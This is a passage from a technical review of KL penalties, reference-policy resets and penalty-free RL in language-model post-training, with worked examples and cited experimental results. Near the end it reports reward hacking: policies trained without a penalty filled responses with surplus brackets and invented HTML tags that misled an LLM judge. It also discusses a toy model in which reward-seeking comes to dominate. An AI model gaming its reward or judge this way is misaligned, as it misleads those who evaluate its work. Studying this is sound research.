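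Plotting reward against KL, as Tang and Munos did, avoids this problem. They attribute the similar curves for K3 in the loss and the correct gradient, mentioned in the previous section, to the small drift in those runs. Applying K3 per token also helps, because it makes the ratios smaller. If a whole response has become less likely by 5 nats, K3 on the response contains a ratio of about 148. Spread evenly over 400 tokens, the same change gives a ratio of about 1.013 at each token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead applied penalties to whole sequences when training diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once. K3 in the loss produced gradient spikes, K1 in the loss let the policy drift without limit, and only K2 in the loss trained stably.

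Tang and Munos found large differences when the drift was large. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, π0, by minimizing KL(π‖π0) with no reward. Per-token K3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, the full sequence gradient reduced it faster, and the cumulative and baseline-corrected versions were faster still. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty on later tokens matters in a real model. It is weaker evidence about RL with a small β, where the penalty is a minor part of the objective.

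### Asynchronous training

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with Dr. GRPO and β = 0.005. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every final test.

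Since no placement has a correct gradient on old samples, unbiasedness cannot explain this stability. More likely, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both help by pulling the policy toward a fixed reference, which limits how far it moves from the earlier versions that generated the data. But when Shah and colleagues used fresh samples from the current policy to train the 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no KL penalty did better than those with β = 0.1.

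## Resetting the reference policy during training

As training proceeds, the policy moves further from π0 and the KL penalty grows. Some developers therefore replace π0 partway through the run with a recent copy of the policy. This is called a reference reset, and the training between two resets is a phase. After a reset, the penalty starts again from zero, and the policy can move away from the new reference as freely as it first moved away from π0.

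### The posterior after several phases

Suppose every phase uses the same reward and the same β and runs until it reaches its optimum. Each phase then multiplies the policy it started from by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, like the exact iterations in the earlier account of stopping PPO early. After i phases,

π_i(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp( i·r(y)/β ),

which is the tilted posterior for β/i. If β differs between phases, the values of 1/β add up.

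In the Bayesian reading, each phase conditions on the same evidence again. The prior's contribution to the log odds between two responses stays fixed while the reward's contribution grows, so the prior matters less with every phase. With unlimited resets, the policy approaches π0 restricted to the highest-reward responses. This limit maximizes reward, but unlike the result of training at β = 0, it is unique, because responses with equal rewards keep their odds under π0.

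The table follows the running example through three phases at β = 0.5. A and B stay at 3:1 throughout.

| Phases completed | Equivalent β | W | Expected reward | KL from π0 | KL from the phase's own reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.831 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 0.782 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.016 |

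A developer who measures KL only from the current reference gets the values in the last column, which shrink while the total drift keeps growing. The three phase values add up to 0.514 nats, well below the true total of 0.890, so measuring the total drift requires keeping the original model and comparing against it.

The tilt accumulates across phases even if each one stops short of its optimum. If each phase closes only half of the log-odds gap to its optimum, three phases end at the posterior for β ≈ 0.33, with W at 6.9%, and later phases tilt the policy further. Regular resets remove the fixed target that slow training would approach with a fixed reference, so the number of phases determines the strength of the tilt.

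Resets also make distortions permanent. In the earlier run without a penalty, the ratio of A to B drifted from 3:1 to 6.2:1. If the developer resets the reference at that point, 6.2:1 becomes the new prior odds, and nothing in the objective moves the ratio back toward 3:1.

Errors in the reward model compound in the same way. When the reward model overrates the worthless B, two phases at β = 0.5 cut the gold reward from 0.30 to 0.05, and a third cuts it to 0.007. By this calculation, resets should make overoptimization worse.

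The β/i result also assumes the reverse KL. With K3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, each phase moves the policy toward the forward-KL optimum. Three phases at β = 0.5 then leave W at 2.9%, whereas a fixed reference with β/3 leaves it at 9.3%. To match the three phases, a fixed reference needs β ≈ 0.05, a tenth of 0.5 rather than a third.

### Recipes in use

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on the recipe it also published as ProRL, describes using hard resets while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team trained the model with a modified GRPO on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. At each hard reset, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's internal state, which holds running averages of past gradients. They reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped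 improving, sometimes alongside a sudden rise in KL, rather than at fixed intervals.

The recipe was a sequence of eight runs. Run 1 became unstable near its end, and extending it without a reset caused a sharp drop in scores on Codeforces programming problems. Run 2 started from a hard reset with otherwise unchanged settings, and validation scores rose again. Two more hard resets came in runs 6 and 7, when the team also doubled the responses per prompt from 16 to 32. The final model beat its starting point by about 15 percentage points on mathematics and 14 on coding. These gains come from the whole recipe, which also added training data and a penalty for responses that never ended.

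The stated reason for resetting is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates. This is surprising because the coefficient was 0.0001, so a response would need a KL of 10,000 nats to lose one unit of reward. At 0.0001, the posterior is already almost exactly π0 restricted to the best-scoring responses. Four phases would lower the effective coefficient to a quarter of that, but the difference would be undetectable by sampling, so any effect the resets had in these runs did not come from changing the target.

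The choice of KL estimator may explain why the reset helped. The NVIDIA team used K3 in the loss, and its gradient with respect to a token's log-probability contains the ratio π0/π. If training has made a token 10,000 times less likely, that gradient times the KL coefficient of 0.0001 is about 1, as large as a typical normalized reward. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of long responses contains millions of tokens, so some may still appear. A reset returns every ratio to 1. Clearing the optimizer state may also have helped, and the report has no experiment that separates the two effects.

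According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, *DeepSeekMath* reset the reference policy whenever its developers retrained the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, reset the reference policy periodically.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 and K2 using the policy that generated the current batch, π_k, as the reference, so the reference changes at every iteration. The loss has no separate KL term. For each sampled response, the loss is the squared difference between β·log(π/π_k) and the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline were β·log Z, computed under π_k, the loss would be zero exactly when π is π_k tilted by exp(r/β). This is called a mirror-descent update, and if each update were exact, T iterations would give the tilted posterior for β/T.

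K2 uses the average reward as the baseline, and k1.5 discusses both that and an estimate of β·log Z. The average reward is always too low, which biases the update toward leaving the policy unchanged. In the running example at β = 0.5, minimizing this loss exactly for one iteration leaves W at 24% instead of the target 16.9%. The bias shrinks quickly as β grows. Ten iterations at β = 5 have the same combined target and leave W at about 17.0%.

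**Moving averages.** Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference. Suppose the policy has one score per response and each step moves the reference a fraction τ of the way toward the policy. If the policy keeps up with its target, each step adds τ·r/β to the reference's log probability, so 1/τ steps have the effect of one reset. With τ = 0.005 and β = 0.5, the running example reaches the three-phase posterior after 400 steps, without the sudden drop in the penalty that a hard reset causes.

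TR-DPO resets the reference in DPO, which trains without a reward model, by copying the policy into the reference after a fixed number of updates. The resets are meant to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. Elastic Reset, an older method, instead resets the policy. It periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its weights, then restarts that average from the initial model.

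### Why a smaller coefficient might not be enough

If i phases at β, with a reset after each, reach the same policy as one run at β/i, a developer could skip the resets and set a smaller β. Starting with a weak penalty does make training harder, for the same reasons that cause coverage collapse, in which the best responses become too rare to recover. But a developer can start with a stronger penalty without using resets, by keeping π0 as the reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in phase i.

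When every phase reaches its optimum, that schedule and the resets are nearly the same training run. At the start of phase i, the reference is π0·exp((i−1)·r/β), up to normalization. Therefore

β·log(π/π_(i−1)) = β·log(π/π0) − (i−1)·r + constant,

and subtracting the average of this from the expected reward gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_(i−1)) = i · ( E_π[r] − (β/i)·KL(π‖π0) ) + constant.

The reset objective is i times the scheduled one plus a constant, so both have the same optimum and their gradients point in the same direction at every policy. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales its steps to the size of the gradient, so it would largely cancel the factor i. With K1 in the reward, each sample also gives the same update up to the factor i, once a baseline has removed the constant.

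If resets beat the schedule in an experiment, one of the assumptions must have failed. Either the phases did not reach their posteriors, so the reset kept a policy that the schedule would have pulled back toward π0, or the penalty was not the reverse KL.

### Experiments on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues compared all three options on summarizing Reddit posts. They used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward, and trained the proxy reward models on 278,496 pairs of summaries that it had labelled. They then trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies, in two sizes each, using Dr. GRPO with one gradient step per batch, and reset the reference every 200 steps whether or not the reward had stalled. The table gives the percentage of test summaries that the gold reward model scored above a reference summary.

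| Policy | Before RL | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases and nothing for the larger Qwen model. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them. Resets did almost nothing for DPO.

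The two GRPO columns use different coefficients. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues searched values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The ranges are consistent under the β/i rule, since six phases at 0.3 correspond to a fixed coefficient of 0.05. They plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model for the whole range of fixed coefficients, and no value matched the run with resets.

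One experiment compared β = 0.06 without resets to β = 0.3 with resets. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the β/i rule predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Gold reward depends only on the policy, so the runs must have ended at different policies. Each value of the average proxy reward has only one tilted posterior, so at least one run was not at a posterior. Plotting proxy reward against KL from π0 would show which run was closer to the posterior, because that run would have less KL at the same proxy reward.

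They also tested the schedule alone, keeping the reference fixed and setting the coefficient to β/i in phase i. It clearly beat a constant coefficient, which fits the idea that a policy can follow a gradually weakening penalty more easily than one that is weak from the start. It still did worse than the resets, a gap that could not arise if each phase were optimized exactly.

The estimator may be one cause. These runs used the standard penalty in Hugging Face's TRL library, which puts K3 in the loss, so neither the β/i rule nor the equivalence with the schedule holds exactly. As the policy moves away from π0, the ratio π0/π also makes K3 noisier, and a reset removes that noise. Repeating the comparison with K1 in the reward, instead of K3 in the loss, would test this.

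Resets helped less on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The win rate went from 16.9% with a fixed reference to 17.4% with resets for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion, and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. When the whole pipeline ran with three random seeds at 1.5 billion parameters, resets did better once and worse twice. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and stopped early when the training win rate peaked, so they may have had time for only a few phases.

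### Flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain on summaries to training reaching a flat optimum, where small changes to the network's weights barely reduce the expected reward. They argue that gradient descent tends to settle in flat regions if it runs long enough after the reward has stopped rising, and that at a flat optimum, similar responses rarely get very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a large jump in the proxy score between them must be an error, so the reward model is accurate on a policy if such jumps are rare among its responses.

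To quantify the last step, they suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5, while the proxy reward model's scores differ by more than 2. The reward model then assigns at least 88% probability to a choice that labelers would make at most 62% of the time. If a tenth of the policy's response pairs are like this, the reward model's average loss on predicting preferences exceeds the best achievable loss by at least 0.013 nats.

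On this account, each reset starts a new phase from a region where the reward model is accurate, and the strong penalty keeps the policy near it. The schedule does not do this, because its penalty is still measured from π0. In a Pythia 1B run tracked to test this account, the gradient grew suddenly and the reward rose at the start of each phase. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses all fell.

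The fall in the gradient is weak support by itself, since the gradient of the penalized objective shrinks whenever the policy approaches the current phase's posterior. The fall in the reward model's loss is more informative, because a reward model usually becomes less accurate as the policy drifts, but this one became more accurate late in each phase.

In runs of 1,500 steps, resetting the reference policy less often gave more gold reward at the same KL. Ackermann and colleagues chose 200 steps between resets because 400 required too much computation.

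### Approximate Policy Mirror Descent

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the paper on coverage collapse, arrives at a similar method while studying a different problem. It assumes that the reward is correct and analyzes how many samples and gradient steps a run needs to maximize it. Its algorithm, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), alternates between copying the current policy into the reference and training until the policy is close to that reference tilted by exp(r/β).

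The proof that exact phases reach the maximum is short. After i phases the policy is the optimum for β/i, so its objective is at least that of any other policy, including π0 restricted to optimal responses. If π0 gives optimal responses probability p, the restricted policy earns the maximum reward and has a KL of log(1/p). Therefore

shortfall in reward after i phases ≤ (β/i) · log(1/p).

The probability of an optimal response never falls along this path, because no response has a higher reward.

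In the earlier example, π0 gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and a near miss, with reward 0.97, a probability of 1/3. If each phase is solved exactly at β = 1, the best response reaches 40% after ten phases and two thirds after 46. A single phase with a fixed reference needs β ≈ 0.02 to reach two thirds, and at that β ordinary gradient steps first push the best response's probability toward zero.

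Strong regularization makes each phase easy in two ways. First, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the target never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of e, about 2.7, so no response has to recover from a probability near zero. Second, when the near miss starts to gain too much probability, the penalty is strong enough to stop it while the best response is still common. For policies with fixed features and one trainable linear layer, the paper proves that the remaining gap in the objective is at most the gradient times a factor that grows with the largest ratio between the target and the policy. A strong penalty keeps that ratio below a constant, so a small gradient means that the phase is almost finished.

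Even if each phase ends only within a small KL of its target, the final shortfall is at most (β/T)·log(2C), where C is the base model's coverage and T is the number of phases. With C = 6 and β = 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes 249 phases. Every policy along the way then produces an optimal response at least half as often as π0 does, on at least 80% of prompts.

With resets, the number of gradient steps needed to reach a tolerance ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, but with a fixed reference it grows exponentially in 1/√ε. This is a large advantage only at extreme precision. Ignoring constants, 1/ε³ falls below the proven minimum for a fixed reference only when ε is smaller than about 0.0001. The paper's test results are more encouraging at moderate precision. On the small example that took 7,364 steps with a fixed reference, a version that reset every 100 steps converged much sooner,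 and its coverage kept improving throughout.

Resets preserve the base model's coverage but do not add to it. If π0 produces the only good response once in a million attempts, training still has to sample that response in the first phase, and the number of samples the theorems require grows in proportion to C.

In the theory, the penalty sets the target, and PPO's clip limits the noise from large probability ratios when a phase reuses old samples. For rewards between −R and R, the clip should allow ratios from exp(−2R/β) to exp(2R/β), the narrowest range that is sure to contain the target's ratios. PPO's common range of 0.8 to 1.2 fits β ≈ 10R, a very strong penalty, although PPO clips single tokens and the theory treats a response as one unit. The paper notes that practitioners often depart from its advice by taking only one to four gradient steps per batch and by using a penalty that is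 weak or tied to the original model, or no penalty at all.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Both accounts favor a strong penalty, regular resets and phases long enough for the policy to settle, so the result on longer phases supports both. They differ on what a reset improves. According to Ackermann and colleagues, a reset improves the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, and the gain appears in gold reward. In the APMD analysis, a reset helps the policy optimize the reward it was given, so the gain should appear in proxy reward even if the proxy is perfect.

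The comparison at 1,200 steps favours the first account on the summarization task, because the runs had similar proxy rewards and differed only in gold reward. If resets helped only by improving optimization, the run with resets should have reached a higher proxy reward.

Another result from the same paper suggests that flatness is not the whole explanation. The gradient penalty described earlier seeks flat optima directly, without resets or a KL penalty. In a sweep on Pythia 1B and the same summarization task, its best win rate was 58.4%, far below the 78.1% for resets and slightly below the 62.2% for a fixed reference. Each setting had a single seed, and the runs may have differed in length. On AlpacaFarm, however, the gradient penalty beat resets at all three model sizes.

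Resets do not help DPO, but this result is inconclusive because it has at least two possible explanations. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO has no reward model and so no sharp peaks to avoid. But DPO also learns from fixed pairs of responses instead of its own samples, so it cannot lose coverage of its training data in the way that a policy gradient can.

Training against the gold reward would be a cleaner test, because resets could not make the reward more accurate and any remaining gain over the schedule would have to come from optimization. Recording how often the policy samples the best responses to each prompt would test the coverage account directly. If there were only a few hundred possible responses, an experimenter could also compute each phase's posterior exactly and check whether the policy had reached it before each reset, which is an assumption of the β/i rule.

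## Reasoning reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but changes the policy it is measured against. Many developers of reasoning models instead remove the penalty by setting β to zero, so training maximizes reward alone. The reference policy π0 then matters only as the starting point for training.

### Who dropped the penalty and why

Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with checkable rewards has generally removed the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from its base model. Their examples are Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. They list Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty to keep training stable. But K2's penalty is on drift from the policy that generated the current batch, so it doesn't hold the policy near the original model either.

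Some developers drop the penalty for only part of a run. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects on models that take images as well as text. MM-Eureka trains general reasoning without a penalty, then adds one in a later stage on specialized subjects. OThink-MR1 gradually strengthens the penalty during training.

*Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a company report on a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained with GRPO on multiple-choice questions, gives the most explicit reasons for dropping the KL penalty. The report sets β to zero because the policy diverged substantially with or without the penalty, a copy of the reference model takes extra computation, and the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers had found that GRPO can train stably without the penalty.

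The divergence argument is weaker than it looks. With a 0/1 reward, a policy can always answer a prompt correctly at a KL of only log(1/p), where p is the success rate of the reference policy π0 on that prompt. That is 0.92 nats in the running example and 4.6 nats on a prompt that π0 solves 1% of the time. Drifting further on that prompt does not improve accuracy. If a policy drifts far beyond this despite the penalty, the coefficient was too small to restrain it.

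The time and memory saved by dropping the KL penalty depend on the model's size. In the mathematics runs of Ackermann and colleagues, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Scoring the responses with a reference model takes less time than an update, so it would add less than 1% to the time per step. The memory for a second copy of the model matters more at 32 billion parameters. In the experiments below, training without the penalty is stable in some settings but not in others.

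### Many optima instead of one

With β = 0 and a 0/1 reward, every policy in the running example that never answers W is optimal, as the first section noted. A real mathematics problem has far more correct responses than the example, since every text that ends in the right answer gets a reward of 1. These responses vary in length, and some use unusual methods or faulty reasoning.

A tiny KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that are always correct. As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches 75% A and 25% B, which has the lowest KL from π0 of all always-correct policies. At β = 0.001, the optimum is still unique, although the "always A" policy falls only 0.0003 short of the best objective.

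The KL penalty matters most as a tie-breaker when the reward cannot distinguish good reasoning from bad. Adly and colleagues warn that a model can reach the right choice on a multiple-choice question through incorrect reasoning and still be rewarded. If the reference policy produces sound reasoning three times as often as a lucky guess, the posterior keeps that ratio. Without the penalty, a model that always guesses correctly is just as optimal as one that always reasons correctly.

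### Where ordinary gradients lead

The training dynamics determine which optimum a run approaches. The section on PPO followed the exact gradient of expected reward in the running example, with one adjustable score (logit) per response, until W had fallen to 16.9%. Each score moves at the rate

p(y) · ( r(y) − average reward ),

where p(y) is the current probability of the response. At the start the average reward is 0.4, so the score of A rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score of B at only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The gap then feeds itself, since a larger share for A makes its score rise faster still.

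The table follows this path up to 99.9% accuracy and compares it with the tilted posterior that has the same accuracy.

| Share correct | A, gradient | B, gradient | A to B, gradient | A, posterior | B, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 3:1 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 4.6:1 | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 8:1 | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| 97% | 90.6% | 6.4% | 14:1 | 72.8% | 24.2% |
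| 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 24:1 | 74.2% | 24.8% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74:1 | 74.9% | 25.0% |

B gains probability until accuracy reaches about 70%. After that, probability moves from both B and W to A, and beyond 90% accuracy B is rarer than it was before training, even though B is always correct. At 97% accuracy the policy is 0.88 nats from π0, while the posterior with the same accuracy is 0.77 nats away. If training continued forever, the policy would always choose A.

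But the collapse is slow. The advantage of a correct response equals the share of wrong responses, so the push that separates A from B fades as W disappears. Going from 97% to 99.9% accuracy takes about twenty times as long as going from 40% to 97%. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which speeds up this late phase. With large groups, it takes only about four times as long as the early phase, but the policy still passes through the same mixtures of A, B and W.

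A natural-gradient update, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes, would keep A and B at 3:1. The ordinary gradient contains the factor p(y) because changing the score of a rare response barely affects the distribution. The natural gradient divides out this factor, so every score moves at the rate r(y), up to a shared constant. A and B have the same reward, so their scores rise equally, and at 97% accuracy the policy answers A 72.8% of the time and B 24.2%.

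*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves the general rule for ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores. The log odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference between the two outcomes' values of probability times advantage. In the running example, that rate is the probability of W times the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The paper concludes that maximizing expected reward causes collapse whatever the optimization algorithm. This is too strong, because the natural gradient increases the same expected reward without changing the odds of A to B. Ordinary gradient ascent is closer than the natural gradient to language-model training, though a language model's scores depend on shared weights.

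In the paper's experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO collapsed mostly to one region, despite an added bonus for randomness. It may have collapsed to this region because it was easier to reach from the corner where every episode started, or because of chance in the early samples.

Longer training could in principle bring back a rare response. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the same dependence on current probability for GRPO-style updates without the KL penalty or clipping. In their analysis, a common, good token first gains probability while a rare, better one hardly changes. Once the common token has almost all the probability, its growth stalls, and occasional samples of the better token start to shift probability from the common token to the better one.

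This recovery requires the rare response to get a higher reward than the common one. In the running example A and B get the same reward, so once W is gone B stays rare. The second stage is more plausible with graded rewards, or on prompts where the common response is wrong, although it can take extremely long if the good response starts out very rare.

Yao and colleagues propose learning only from responses that score below the group's average, and report that this improves accuracy while largely preserving the base model's diversity. In the running example, though, the average update from W alone points in the same direction as the full gradient but is smaller, so A would still outgrow B. The benefit they measured may come from less noise, since rewarding a single sampled A raises A at B's expense, while punishing a sampled W raises both. It may also come from effects in a real network that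 a table of separate scores leaves out.

A very small KL penalty changes little in a run of ordinary length. Suppose β = 0.001 and the gradient of the penalty is exact. At 97% accuracy, the pull back toward 3:1 is almost 90 times weaker than the push away from it. The ratio keeps growing until accuracy reaches about 99.996%, when it is above 200:1, and only then does it start to fall back toward 3:1. With the penalty, the objective has a unique optimum, but a run that stops at 97% accuracy ends almost exactly where it would have without one.

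### What still ties the policy to its starting point

Even without a KL penalty, the policy starts at π0 and learns only from responses it samples. Reasoning runs are also short and use small steps. For example, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of 10^-6 in *Self-Aligned Reward*. As shown earlier, if each step made only a small change to the distribution, stopping after a fixed number of steps would give a tilted posterior. PPO-style clipping limits each step but not the total drift.

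All prompts share the same weights, so training can't adjust the distribution for each prompt separately. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-1 part of the weight update, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, recovered more than 99% of the performance gain. In experiments with eight models and seven algorithms, this part grew linearly during training, so the final update could be predicted from early in the run. Such a simple change is unlikely to change the model's behaviour separately for each prompt. But low rank doesn't imply low KL, because a large rank-1 update can still change the distribution a lot, and the result doesn't show whether equally good responses keep their original odds.

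Because π0 matters only as the starting point, small differences in it can have large effects. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies this with a simple model of the same rich-get-richer process. The group wants to know how far the properties a model gets from pretraining and early fine-tuning shape what it becomes after heavy RL.

Shared weights can also let the less common response win. Suppose there are n kinds of prompt. On each kind, A is a trick that works only there, while B is a general strategy that works on all of them and has a single shared score. Each kind of prompt pushes up its own A, but all n push up B. B's score therefore rises faster than each A's score when n times B's probability exceeds A's probability. In the running example, A starts three times as likely as B, so B loses with two kinds of prompt and wins with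 four. If B were ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many kinds of prompt. The posterior would keep the 3:1 ratio on every prompt for any n.

*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of boundary in a toy model of reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward, rather than earning it without such reasoning. Even when reward-seeking starts out less probable, enough extra variety in the training tasks can make it dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post hypothesises that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. The calculation above suggests that dropping the penalty would matter for this, because a strategy that is rare under π0 can then come to dominate by being useful on many tasks, even those where a more common response is equally good.

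### Runs with and without the penalty

Three papers trained language models both with and without a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the AlpacaFarm rows, which give the percentage of matches won against a reference response. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, while MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images.

| Work | Model and test | Source of reward | Before RL | With penalty | Without |
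|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | Answer and format check | 57.8 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVerse | Answer and format check | 35.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, five mathematics sets | Answer check | 41.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Answer and format check | 3.0 | 44.2 | 52.1 |
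| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Answer and format check | 37.5 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Language-model judge | 3.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Language-model judge | 37.5 | 55.5 | 1.9 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | 12.8 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | 20.6 | 27.6 | 21.7 |
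| Ackermann and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | 26.3 | 52.8 | 44.2 |

Dropping the penalty gave better results in every row with a checked answer and worse results in every row with a judge or a reward model. Several of the differences are too small to mean much on their own. The half-billion-parameter GSM8K runs had three random seeds each. In those runs, dropping the penalty raised the score from 44.2 to 52.1 under a checked reward, which was well outside the noise, and lowered it from 24.2 to 20.7 under the judge, which was not clearly larger than the noise.

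The model that Hong and colleagues trained without a KL penalty learned faster and was ahead at most points in the run, but its MathVista score later fell while the model with the penalty kept improving slowly. The unpenalized model also scored lower on general tests of image understanding, and its results fluctuated more. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting.

Their remedy weakens the penalty on correct responses to hard prompts. If d is the share of wrong answers in the group, they multiply the coefficient for correct responses by 1 − exp(e·(d − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718. This factor is 0.29 when one response in eight is correct and 0.74 when half are. With this rule, scores rose to 66.1 on MathVista and 40.1 on MathVerse, higher than with the full penalty or none. This is consistent with the earlier result that a single β penalizes too strongly wherever correct answers are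 rare under π0. They did not measure whether the model kept its variety of correct answers.

In Han and colleagues' experiment on text mathematics, removing the KL penalty (β = 0.001) raised average accuracy by 0.6 points. The change on individual test sets ranged from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 0.3. When they added a length penalty to the reward, removing the KL penalty gained 0.2 points. They interpret the small gaps as a sign that the policy stays near the base model even without the KL penalty.

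The size of β explains the small gaps just as well, since at 0.001 a response must drift by 100 nats to lose 0.1 of reward. The test would also miss most changes in diversity, because Han and colleagues evaluated with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A policy that answers A 75% of the time and one that answers A every time get the same score. Their result shows that such a small penalty hardly affects the model's greedy answers, but not that models trained with and without it are otherwise alike.

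The pattern reversed for one of their rewards, which included a bonus for responses to which the model assigns much higher probability with the question than without it. This bonus tends to favour short, relevant answers. With it, removing the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3% and shortened responses from 602 to 560 tokens. The change is small, but in the direction expected if the unpenalized policy increased the bonus at the expense of correctness.

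The severe failures of unpenalized GRPO in *Target Policy Optimization* have a different cause. A two-layer transformer, trained from scratch, had to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Removing the KL penalty raised GRPO's error from 14.5% to 66.6% on 7-token sequences and from 27.6% to 92.5% on 8-token sequences. On longer sequences, the model without the penalty learned almost nothing.

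The penalty in this experiment had a coefficient of 0.04 and measured drift from the policy that wrote the batch, which the program reused for four rounds of updates. It limited how far the policy moved while training on old samples. Another test in the paper supports this reading. When the program ignored groups in which all responses earned the same reward, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Only the penalty acts on such groups, and it reverses part of the drift caused by updates from other groups. A developer who drops the penalty on drift from π0 can still limit this kind of drift by taking one step per batch, by clipping, or by penalizing drift from the last policy.

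The worst failure occurred when Ackermann and colleagues replaced the answer check on GSM8K with a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. Without a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, while the policy trained with a penalty reached 55.5%. In the unpenalized runs, the researchers saw responses full of surplus brackets and invented HTML tags that misled the judge.

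The exact gap is uncertain because there was only one run per setting at this size, but a drop to nearly zero is hard to explain by chance. The AlpacaFarm results are less extreme, probably in part because those runs stopped early, but the two smaller models still gained almost nothing from RL without a penalty.

### Why checkable rewards tolerate β = 0

If the answer check is accurate, all the optima for a prompt at β = 0 are equally good by the developer's measure. They can differ in diversity but not in accuracy. Once nearly every response is correct, the gradient shrinks toward zero. An unpenalized run can therefore level off without doing harm.

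A learned reward usually has a single best response, which may be one the reward model overrates. In the earlier variant of the running example, B scores 2, A scores 1 and W scores 0, so the only optimum at β = 0 is to answer B every time, which earns a gold reward of zero. The gradient also doesn't fade when most responses are good, because a response with a higher score can still gain probability at the expense of the others. A KL penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one overrated response, though its effect may be weak when β is small. Resetting the reference limits how fast the policy moves within a phase but not how far it eventually goes.

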